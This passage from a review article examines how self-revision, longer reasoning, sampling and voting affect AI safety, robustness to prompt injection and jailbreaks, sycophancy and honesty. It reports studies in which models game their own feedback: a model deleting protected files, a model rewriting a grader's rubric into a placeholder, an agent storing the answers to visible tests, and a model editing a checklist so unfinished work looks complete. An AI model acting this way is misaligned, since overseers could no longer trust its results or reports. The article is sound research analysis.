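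Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to formal rules, which show exactly what went wrong. That may be right, but their loop also stops once a response passes verification, which protects safe responses from further changes, as in Kim and colleagues' method. Formal logic also guarantees only that a conclusion follows from the facts supplied. If the language model wrongly reports that the agent didn't click a link, the logic program will reason from that false fact.

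This method has a more basic problem when used for agents. A chatbot can discard a harmful draft before the user sees it, but an agent that has emailed a customer list to an outside company can't take it back. In one of the paper's examples, the agent warned the user about sensitive data only after sharing it, and the system correctly counted this as a violation. Outside a simulation, the check has to happen before the agent acts.

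None of the models in these revision experiments is newer than Claude Opus 4.5, which dates from 2025. Current models may be better at recognizing when a refusal needs no improvement, but these experiments didn't test them.

### Reasoning longer before responding

Many models now write out their reasoning before they respond. Like self-revision, this uses extra computation in sequence, but the model doesn't start with a finished response and a request to improve it.

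In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) varied how long two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, could reason. Longer reasoning often made attacks less successful. For example, the success rate of attacks that hid instructions in web pages fell to zero in most settings. Longer reasoning also helped against a collection of 35 known jailbreaks.

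Human testers also found the model harder to attack when it reasoned longer, needing an average of 11.0 attempts per successful attack at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between all averaged about 16, so the improvement wasn't steady. Each average comes from only 20 successful attacks. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the difference between the lowest and highest levels would be about two standard errors.

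But longer reasoning gave little protection when an automated attacker could reword a harmful request up to 25 times. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the task. The attacker often removed the signs of harmful intent, leaving a question that the model's policies allowed it to answer, such as one about online privacy. Longer reasoning can't settle what an unclear rule should allow, though it can help a model apply a clear one.

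Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar pattern in 12 open models. They extended the reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop. As the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of hidden instructions to ignoring about 75%. However, refusal rates for ordinary harmful requests hardly changed. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% at every length.

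In this study, encouraging a model to keep thinking did not make it refuse less, which suggests that extra computation alone doesn't explain the drift that Yang and colleagues found. The drift may instead come from asking the model to update a finished response, although the two studies used different models and prompts.

More reasoning can improve safety when the harm isn't obvious. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested requests whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when the model combines several pieces of information. The share of safe responses rose from 72% with low reasoning effort to 91% with medium effort, but only to 92% with high effort. Extra reasoning helps less if a model already recognizes a request as harmful. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes earlier research in which poorly aligned models recognized harmful prompts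 and seemed ready to refuse for most of their reasoning, but their likelihood of refusing fell sharply just before they responded.

The model's training matters too. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, found that extra computation helped mainly when a model was already fairly resistant to the attack. Most of their tests used manipulated images, so the finding may not apply equally to text.

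Longer reasoning can also increase risk if attackers can read it, because it may contain harmful information even when the final answer is a refusal. When Wu and colleagues counted harmful content in the reasoning, the share of harmful requests that a model handled safely fell by 20 to 40 percentage points as the reasoning grew longer. Part of this decline is unavoidable, because a longer text has more chances to include something harmful.

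## Can a model game its own feedback while revising?

Self-revision can also go wrong on harmless tasks when the feedback comes from an evaluator that makes mistakes. Each round tends to move the draft towards whatever the evaluator rewards, which can lead to reward hacking. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking because the model's parameters stay the same and only the text in its prompt (its context) changes.

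Often the same model writes and evaluates the response, under different instructions. If it mistakes ornate phrasing for good writing, it will add ornate phrases when writing and rate them highly when evaluating, so neither step corrects the mistake.

### An experiment with college essays

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Jane Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) gave the first clear demonstration of a model gaming its own feedback. The researchers started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of a model graded each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality, and suggested improvements. Another copy then rewrote the essay. Five rounds produced a series of six versions, including the original. The researchers ran every essay under four settings, which gave 92 series each for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

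Three people graded each version with the same rubric. None of them saw the feedback or more than one version from the same series, so they couldn't give an essay credit for seeming to improve.

GPT-3.5 and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. Over the rounds, the scores GPT-3.5 gave rose and then levelled off well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar was the only category in which both sets of scores kept rising. The human scores for depth, detail and style stopped improving after one round or fell in the last few.

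The effect was weaker in GPT-4. Its scores were also too high, but the human scores rose in the later rounds as well. This might mean stronger models are less prone to the problem, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Why an evaluator without the history matters

The researchers also had GPT-3.5 grade each version without seeing earlier drafts or feedback, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. This is the most informative comparison in the study because the model and the rubric were the same and only the history was missing. GPT-3.5 could grade the revised essays reasonably well, but it overrated them when it had taken part in the revision.

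Jane Pan and colleagues suggest that the writer and evaluator are prone to the same shortcuts because they are the same model. That can't be the whole explanation, since a fixed weakness should also have affected the evaluator that was given no history. Perhaps an evaluator gives higher scores for effort when it can see that the writer followed its advice, but the experiment didn't test this.

In the four settings, the writer and the evaluator each received either one or three previous rounds. When both received the same amount of history, the gap between the model's scores and the human scores was clear, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When they received different amounts, the gap was not statistically significant. The total amount of history doesn't explain this, because the settings with different amounts included more history than the setting with one round each, where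 the gap was clear.

However, each setting had only 23 essays, so a gap may exist even where it wasn't statistically significant. A direct test of whether the gap differed between settings would be stronger evidence.

An operator can have a fresh copy of the evaluator, with no history, grade the final draft, which takes one extra model call. But revision can still exploit flaws in a fresh evaluator. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which one language model revised the instructions of another. One revision adopted a judge model's preferred vocabulary, which raised the share of explanations the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0% but did not make the system more precise at identifying defects.

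A revision can also exploit the software around the evaluator. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a model that was revising a grader's instructions to bring the grader's ratings of code closer to human ratings. The model replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The grader then returned text with no ratings, and the software filled in a default of 3 out of 5. Those 3s happened to be closer to the human average, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the broken instructions.

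Wahi's remedy is to add fixed checks that the judge can't overrule and test cases that a system can pass only by cheating. This is one practitioner's account, without a controlled comparison, so it doesn't show how much these measures help.

### Harm to a goal that nobody scores

In the essay experiment, the evaluator measured quality badly. Revision can also do harm when the evaluator measures its goal correctly, if the goal leaves out something that matters.

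Alexander Pan and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model can game feedback while revising. They had GPT-4 revise Twitter posts to attract more engagement, and the posts became more toxic as engagement rose. In another test, an agent based on GPT-3.5 tried to delete protected files so it could complete more of its task.

Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, repeated the Twitter experiment with four models and tested several remedies. The table shows the share of runs in which toxicity tended to rise over the rounds. "Safety-first prompt" means instructions that put safety ahead of the task, and LCO is the researchers' own method:

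| Model | No remedy | Safety-first prompt | LCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% | 42.1% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4 | 76.0% | 70.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 68.8% | 35.0% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.0% | 70.0% | 52.6% |

By chance alone, toxicity would rise in about half of the runs. It rose clearly more often than that for three of the models and slightly more often for GPT-3.5. With LCO, toxicity rose in about half of the runs or fewer for all four models. The safety-first prompt worked well for two models and poorly for the other two.

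LCO first asks the model to list three to five safety constraints for the task. It then generates several drafts, combines and rewrites them, and selects partly by a toxicity classifier's scores. Most of the improvement came from the list. For GPT-4, the list alone lowered the share from 76.0% to 41.7%. This makes sense if the original problem was that the instructions never mentioned toxicity. It also means the remedy depends on the model thinking of the right constraints in advance.

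### Security flaws in revised code

Security is easy to lose in the same way, because a program can gain features and pass its tests while becoming less secure. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o spend ten rounds revising 24 short programs that handled things like passwords and database queries. A scanner that looks for known patterns of insecure code found more vulnerabilities in the final version than in the original in 43.7% of 96 series of revisions. The rate was 52.8% when the model was asked to add features, and 28.6% even when it was asked to improve security.

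Three other models had much lower rates, at 10.5% for GPT-5 nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3, but these include only critical and high-severity flaws. The GPT-4o rate includes flaws of every severity, so the lower rates don't show that the other models are safer.

One remedy is to run the scanner after every round and reject any revision that adds a flaw. In a test with GPT-5 nano, this cut the share of series with new serious flaws from 11.5% to zero by the scanner's own count. But according to an independent reviewer, Claude Opus 4.5, the share of series with more hidden security problems rose from 12.5% to 20.8%. For example, a model asked to simplify some code deleted the function that checked user input. The scanner missed this because the remaining code matched none of its patterns.

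Chen and colleagues suggest that a model treats a clean scan as proof of safety and so makes larger changes. Their data don't support this, since the total number of changed lines was almost the same with the scanner (71,348) as without it (71,998). The increase may also be partly chance, since the difference is only about 1.6 standard errors if each percentage comes from 96 series. The result is good evidence that the scanner failed to prevent hidden damage, but weaker evidence that it caused more.

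The researchers' full method identifies the parts of a program that protect it, such as input and permission checks, and rejects revisions that remove them. It also runs the tests and the scanner, limits the size of each change, and gives the model a record of past rejections. This lowered the share of series with more hidden problems to 2.1%. However, the model completed only 77% of the requested changes, compared with 100% when no revisions could be rejected.

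### Coding agents that revise until the tests pass

Coding agents routinely write a program, run tests that serve as their evaluator, and revise the program based on the results. *COBALT* (2026) gave models feedback from incorrect tests and found that even the latest models often changed their code to fit the errors. Training on examples with faulty feedback reduced this behavior but didn't eliminate it.

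Correct tests can also be misleading if they cover only part of what the developer wants. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. Agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked the same features in combination, as real use would require. The paper measured the gap between the two pass rates, so an agent that passes 100% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 40 percentage points.

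The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the average gap between visible and hidden test results was about 43 to 48 points. Stronger models generally had smaller gaps, but all of them had one. Large gaps were also more common on larger programs, with the 90th-percentile gap growing by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size.

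In one run, selection and revision combined to produce a bad result. An agent asked to write a C compiler produced a real one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The system selected the table over the real compiler.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. It seems too broad to me to call all of this reward hacking, because an agent that tries to build a working database and fails will have the same gap between visible and hidden test scores as one that only tries to pass the tests. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the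 gap for one database task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent lacked the right feedback. But the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points, and for several other tasks it hardly changed.

The C compiler that Carlini built with a team of Claude agents passed 97.8% of visible tests and 83.3% of hidden ones, a smaller gap. Nearly all the missing points came from invalid programs it should have rejected. The tests used during development contained only valid programs, so nothing had rewarded the agents for rejecting invalid ones.

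### Does more revision widen the gap?

An earlier study in the *SpecBench* appendix followed agents using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 over 100 steps of revision. On Kernel-Bench, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The visible score measured the speed of the small program alone, and the hidden score measured the speed of training a whole model with it. On ALE-Bench, agents improved algorithms for problems such as scheduling. A few test cases were visible, and a larger set was hidden.

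The visible score improved but the hidden score did not in 73.8% of optimizations on Kernel-Bench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench. On Kernel-Bench, the gap between the success rates on the visible and hidden measures grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

These figures probably overstate deliberate gaming. If a small program accounts for 1% of training time, making it twice as fast shortens training by only 0.5%, and ordinary variation in the measurements could hide that. But a developer who relied on the visible score would be misled either way.

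The researchers tested a remedy called retrospection, in which the agent stops to review its past revisions for signs of reward hacking. The table shows how often the visible score improved without the hidden one:

| When the agent reviews its work | Kernel-Bench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
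| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each improvement in the visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing after every improvement helped on one benchmark and did harm on the other. Reviewing 15% of steps helped but reviewing 10% or 20% didn't, which is hard to explain, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The reviews didn't change the agent's goal, which was still to raise the visible score.

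### Revision can reach drafts that sampling almost never finds

If $\pi(y)$ is the chance that a single sample is the response $y$, the chance that best-of-N selection returns it is at most

$$N\,\pi(y)$$

because $y$ has to appear among the $N$ samples first. For a response with a one-in-a-million chance, selection from 100 samples therefore returns it at most 0.01% of the time, however much the reward model overrates it. Revision has no such limit, because each new draft depends on the previous one and on the feedback.

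Suppose a draft needs four unusual features to fool the evaluator, and each independently has a 10% chance of appearing in a fresh draft. All four appear together in 0.01% of drafts, so 100 samples have about a 1% chance of including a draft that fools the evaluator. Now suppose the evaluator rewards each feature separately, and the model keeps the ones it has added. If each round has a 10% chance of adding the next feature, 100 rounds have a 99% chance of adding all four.

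McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, found direct evidence of this difference. They gave models a task in which the only way to get a high reward was to edit a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. GPT-4o mini never did this in 10,000 independent attempts. When it could see its reward, reflect on how to improve and try again, it edited the checklist this way in 2% of runs. Chance is unlikely to explain the increase, because zero successes in 10,000 attempts suggests a true rate probably below 0.03%, and ten independent attempts at that rate would succeed in only 0.3% of runs. With reflection, the rate for more capable models reached up to 97%.

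Because honest work could not earn a high reward, these rates don't show how often models would cheat in ordinary use. On a harder task, reflection never led GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini to tamper with the program that calculated the reward.

*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (Yu, Di and colleagues, 2025) gives one theoretical explanation of how feedback can have this effect. It treats a language model as a mixture of writers with different styles. The drafts in the prompt act as evidence about which writer is at work, so keeping only high-scoring drafts makes the model more likely to continue in the style that produced them.

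Suppose 1% of the mixture is a boastful writer who exaggerates in 80% of drafts and invents a qualification in 30%. The other 99% is a careful writer who exaggerates in 10% of drafts and never invents anything. A fresh draft has a 0.3% chance of containing an invented qualification. If the evaluator favors exaggeration and three exaggerated drafts stay in the prompt, then by Bayes' rule the boastful writer's share rises to 84%, and the chance of an invented qualification in the next draft rises to 25%.

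The researchers proposed this kind of feedback as an improvement and prove that it can find the best answer with fewer samples than best-of-N selection when the reward is accurate. If the reward is wrong, the same process can make a model worse. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* that joining parts of separate drafts can produce text that the model would rarely write in one attempt, although they note that such text isn't necessarily better.

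The extra reach often brings little benefit. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, compared independent sampling with three methods that repeatedly revise the best programs found so far. A revision used about six times as many tokens as a fresh sample. With the same number of tokens, revision beat sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. They consider these margins lower bounds because the revised programs were still improving when the comparison ended.

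The largest apparent advantage of revision over independent sampling came from an exploit. On a task that involved scheduling 300 transactions, one revision method produced a program that scheduled only three of them and scored about five times as high as independent sampling. The method kept building on its highest-scoring programs, so in the worst run the top 69 all used the same exploit. After Oved and colleagues excluded programs that left transactions out, the advantage fell to 2%.

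Revision's greater reach doesn't always make it the riskier method, because some evaluator mistakes involve responses that the model already gives often. In one of Wahi's numerical examples, half of all samples are a worthless response that the evaluator scores highest. A single sample has an average true reward of 0.31, but choosing the highest-scored of four samples lowers the average to 0.05.

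## Which method keeps answers honest?

Suppose a user tells a model, "I think adding vinegar makes bleach clean better. Is that right?" The model might answer yes because it has the chemistry wrong, which is a failure of truthfulness. It might answer yes only because the user expressed an opinion, even though it would have answered a neutral question correctly, which is sycophancy. Whatever its answer, it might also express much more confidence than its accuracy on such questions justifies, which is poor calibration. A method that reduces one of these failures can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

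None of the three rules reliably improves all three properties. Voting makes answers slightly more accurate on average but preserves mistakes the model makes consistently. The effect of best-of-N selection on sycophancy depends on what the reward model favours. Self-revision without outside feedback does little for accuracy and sometimes lowers it. The experiments give more support to comparing extra samples and declining to answer when they disagree, although this also withholds many correct answers.

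### Voting on hard questions

Voting favours a model's most likely answer, so it removes scattered errors but makes consistent ones more common.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often this goes wrong on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Two small models each answered every question at least 64 times:

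| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy of a vote over 64 samples | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised the average, because a few large gains outweighed many smaller losses. If a model gets a question right in 20% of samples but gives one particular wrong answer in 50%, voting lowers its accuracy on that question to nearly zero. If it gets another question right in 45% of samples and its errors are scattered, voting raises its accuracy to nearly 100%, which more than offsets the losses on two questions of the first kind.

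The share of questions made worse counts a loss of one percentage point the same as the largest loss, 47 points, so it shows how common the harm is but not how serious. Llama's result is also less surprising than Qwen's, since Llama did little better than the 25% expected from guessing.

Neither model used extended reasoning. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether reasoning changes the picture by running two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. The model's parameters were the same in both cases, so only the reasoning differed. The main measure was the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If a problem has $n$ wrong samples, of which $n_a$ give the answer $a$, this is

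$$C=\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For example, if three of five wrong samples give the same answer and the other two each give a different one, $C$ is 6/20, or 0.3. Reasoning raised the average $C$ in all ten comparisons, which means that when a reasoning model is wrong, its samples are more likely to give the same wrong answer. For the smaller model, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond.

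But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 36.9% to 13.6%. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and on MATH-500 voting over eight samples achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement both with and without reasoning.

Giving more weight to confident samples didn't help. Althoubi tried seven such methods in 280 combinations of method, model and test, and none was significantly better than an ordinary vote. Bahuguna's measurements suggest why. Even when a sample disagreed with the most common answer, the model typically gave its chosen letter odds of hundreds of millions to one over the next option. The model's reasoning has probably settled the answer by the time it writes the letter, so the odds don't measure whether that reasoning was sound.

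### Medical errors that voting leaves in place

A small gain in accuracy would still be valuable if voting removed the most harmful mistakes. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this with 200 multiple-choice radiology questions in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could plausibly lead to meaningful harm or serious mismanagement if a doctor acted on them. Choosing one of these is a high-risk error.

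The study counts an error as dangerous overconfidence if the wrong option is harmful and the model's samples agree strongly, scoring at least 0.80 on a scale where 1 means every sample chose the same option.

Eight models answered the questions under three conditions: without reference material, with a clinician's explanation that included one distracting sentence, and with retrieved radiology articles. The researchers compared a single answer with a majority vote, usually over 20 samples, though two large DeepSeek models had only three and five:

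| | No reference material | Clinician's explanation | Retrieved articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single answer | 79.3% | 94.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, voting | 80.0% | 94.6% | 81.2% |
| High-risk errors, single answer | 9.4% | 2.8% | 7.4% |
| High-risk errors, voting | 9.1% | 2.8% | 6.9% |
| Dangerous overconfidence, voting | 6.9% | 2.2% | 4.8% |

High-risk errors fell by at most half a percentage point, or one question in 200. Measuring dangerous overconfidence requires several samples, so the study has no figure for single answers and can't show whether voting made it better or worse. But the last two rows show that the samples agreed strongly in 70–79% of the high-risk errors that remained after voting. A doctor who treated agreement as a sign of reliability would have trusted most of these wrong answers.

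Better information helped much more than voting did. In a larger comparison of 34 models, high-risk errors fell from 12.0% of answers without reference material to 2.6% with a clinician's explanation that had no distracting sentence, and dangerous overconfidence fell from 8.0% to 1.6%. The clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote these explanations, so a real search system is unlikely to do as well.

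The same comparison shows that accuracy and overconfidence can rise together. When the researchers replaced simple retrieval with a multi-step process of searching and reasoning, accuracy rose from 76.0% to 78.1%, but dangerous overconfidence rose from 5.7% to 8.0%.

### Asking several different models

Voting between different models helps less when they make the same mistakes, as they often do. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but counting votes doesn't show which one.

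The comparison is slightly unfair to voting, since an operator may not know in advance which model is best. But the three-model committees that Wind and colleagues tested had the same weakness. Without reference material, all three members chose the same wrong option on an average of 5.9% of the radiology questions.

A majority vote can also hide models' uncertainty. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) examined questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, that offered both a plausible falsehood and a noncommittal option such as "I don't know". A majority vote across models chose the falsehood 36.4% of the time, compared with 33.7% for the best single model. A system trained to combine the models' answers chose it 26.1% of the time, and often favoured answers that admitted uncertainty when the models disagreed.

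Suppose four of ten sampled answers repeat a myth, three describe the evidence as mixed and three are "I don't know". Voting selects the myth, and the user never learns that the other six answers didn't support it.

### Declining to answer when samples disagree

A system can use that lost information to decide whether to answer at all. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four AI agents on 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents. Each agent attempted every question ten times. Mehta then used these runs to compare a single answer, a majority vote over three runs, and a system that answers only when all three runs agree:

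| Model | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, vote of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Questions answered when all three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting gained at most two percentage points, while requiring agreement gained 6 to 14 points for three of the four models. For every 100 questions, GPT-5 gives about 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones in a single run, but about 49 right and 7 wrong if all three runs must agree. Requiring agreement therefore withholds 31 right answers to avoid 13 or 14 wrong ones, which may be worthwhile for questions about drug doses but not for trivia.

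Requiring agreement barely helped Gemini, which was wrong on more than a quarter of the questions where all three runs agreed. Comparing the steps it took across runs worked better. Gemini was right on 86.5% of questions when its ten runs used at most two different sequences of actions, but on 41.2% when they used four or more. An agent can apparently reach the same wrong answer by several routes, and comparing only the answers won't reveal this.

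Agreement between a model's runs predicted failures better than the model's own confidence ratings did. Mehta measured how often each signal ranked a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, a test on which guessing would score 50%. Agreement between runs scored 65–74% for the three models tested, while confidence ratings scored 48–55%.

In *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025) explain when this kind of filtering should work. They separate questions that confuse a model from questions that mislead it. Let $\eta$ be the chance that a sample gives one of many scattered wrong answers. Otherwise, the model chooses between the right answer and one tempting wrong answer, and $\delta$ is the chance that it picks the tempting one. A sample is right with probability $(1-\eta)(1-\delta)$ and gives the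 tempting answer with probability $(1-\eta)\delta$.

Suppose the system answers only if all $n$ samples agree, and the scattered answers never all match. When the system does answer, the chance that it is right is

$$\frac{(1-\delta)^n}{(1-\delta)^n+\delta^n}$$

The factor $(1-\eta)^n$ appears in every term and cancels out, so confusing questions make the system answer less often but don't make its answers less reliable. Misleading questions do make its answers less reliable. With three samples, an answer has a 93% chance of being right if $\delta=0.3$ but only a 23% chance if $\delta=0.6$. In the second case, requiring agreement makes the answer less reliable than a single sample, which would be right 40% of the time if $\eta=0$.

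Voting worked well on multiplication problems, where different mistakes usually produce different numbers. With 50 samples from Llama 3 70B, stricter voting thresholds raised the share of correct answers among those given from 61% to 88%.

Declining to answer when samples disagree can fail almost completely on hard science questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples collected by participants in a graduate course. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1 had at least 80% agreement among its 50 samples in 77% of cases, and the most common answer was wrong in 48% of those. Its error rate over all cases was 52%, so declining to answer below 80% agreement would hardly have lowered the error rate of the answers it gave. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini did better when it reasoned step by step, with an error rate of 42% overall and 28% where agreement was high.

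The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions. Ding repeated part of the comparison under controlled conditions and again found that the larger model's answers were more consistent than the smaller model's but no more accurate.

Newer models are right more often, but their remaining errors are still hard to detect. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 financial questions in several versions, for example reworded, translated or with the options reordered. They found that 60% of the errors were on questions with highly consistent answers.

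Consistency still helped identify errors. About 90% of all the answers were that consistent, and 5.8% of them were wrong, compared with 34% of the others. Discarding the inconsistent answers would have lowered the overall error rate by about a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%. In 78% of the remaining errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version, so a stricter threshold would have caught few of them. The two models also shared 3.5 times as many consistent errors as they would have if their mistakes were independent, so comparing their answers would miss many errors too.

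How well agreement between sampled answers predicts correctness varies a lot between models and subjects. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, average agreement was 89% but accuracy was 48%. Operators should therefore not show users the level of agreement as if it were the probability that an answer is right. They should check a sample of questions with known answers to find out how often high-agreement answers are wrong.

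### Selecting the response that agrees with the user

People sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them to one that corrects them, and a reward model trained on their choices can learn the same preference. Best-of-N selection would then favour flattery, which is a form of reward hacking.

The best-known test is from 2023 and used models that are now old. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one of them and asks for comment. They told a version of Claude 1.3 to be sycophantic and drew 4,096 responses to each prompt. They then compared three ways of selecting the best response:

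- the reward model from Claude 2's training
- the same reward model, with text added before the conversation in which the user asks for truthful responses
- an ideal selector that always prefers a truthful response to a sycophantic one

With all three selectors, choosing from more samples made the responses more truthful. The improvement was smallest with the ordinary reward model, somewhat larger when a request for truth was added, and much larger with the ideal selector. For the hardest misconceptions, even with 4,096 samples to choose from, the ordinary reward model selected a sycophantic response about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for the ideal selector.

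The ideal selector returns a sycophantic response only when no truthful one is available, so about 25% of the hardest misconceptions had no truthful response among the 4,096. For another 50%, a truthful response existed, but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher. The reward model therefore selected a sycophantic response in about two thirds of the cases where a truthful one was available. The test was deliberately severe, because the model was instructed to flatter the user and a truthful response often had to outscore a great many sycophantic ones.

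In a more ordinary test, with up to 32 samples and no instruction to flatter, selection with the Claude 2 reward model reduced two forms of sycophancy. The model was less likely to change an answer to match the user's suggestion or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Selection reduced sycophancy further when the added text asked for truthful responses, which is an easy change for an operator to make.

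In the study, the reward model scored sycophantic responses higher than truthful ones 95% of the time when the truthful responses were corrections without any explanation and each sycophantic response was the highest-scored of 4,096. When the truthful responses explained why the user was wrong, they usually scored higher. Even for the hardest misconceptions, the sycophantic response then scored higher only 45% of the time.

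More recent evidence suggests that human preferences reward agreement less consistently than this history might imply. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as sycophantic only when the situation calls for correction or doubt. They examined people's choices between responses in three datasets. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, people preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples people from five countries.

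The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right, but there were exceptions that depended on the dataset. When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. How sycophantic a selector is may therefore depend heavily on the data its developer used.

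A reward model's slight preference for agreement has more effect as N grows. Suppose half of a model's samples agree with a mistaken user, and the reward model scores the agreeing response higher in 58% of pairs that contain one of each. If both kinds of response have normally distributed scores with the same spread, best-of-N selection returns an agreeing response 63% of the time with 16 samples, 67% with 64 and 73% with 1,000.

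Information about the user can also make all the samples more sycophantic before selection. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models. Voting can't correct this if the profile makes agreement the most common response. An operator could instead draw some samples without the profile or the user's stated opinion and check whether the answer changes.

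### Drafts that repeat earlier mistakes

In self-revision, a mistake in one draft becomes part of the prompt for the next. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, measured how much harm this does by giving models a wrong solution to a problem, telling them to check it, and then asking for a new solution. They used problems that strong open models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The table shows accuracy on problems from two mathematics competitions:

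| Model | AIME 2025, no draft | AIME 2025, one wrong draft | HMMT 2025, no draft | HMMT 2025, one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 61.0% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 49.7% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% |

For GPT-OSS-20B, discarding a wrong draft and starting again would work almost three times as well as revising it. The strongest models lost much less by revising, but their losses are uncertain because the two tests contained only 13 and 21 problems.

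These figures overstate the harm in ordinary use, where some first drafts are right and a right draft usually helps. But Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B revise its own drafts, right or wrong, over several rounds. Its accuracy gradually fell, while the accuracy of majority voting over independent samples from the same model steadily rose.

Failure to notice the mistake explains only part of the problem. Even when the prompt said that the draft was wrong and warned against copying it, most models did substantially worse than with no draft. The researchers studied this with the Game of 24, a puzzle in which players combine four numbers to make 24. They represented each solution as a tree of arithmetic operations and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions written after seeing the wrong draft were closer to it than solutions written without it, so the models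 were reusing parts of its structure.

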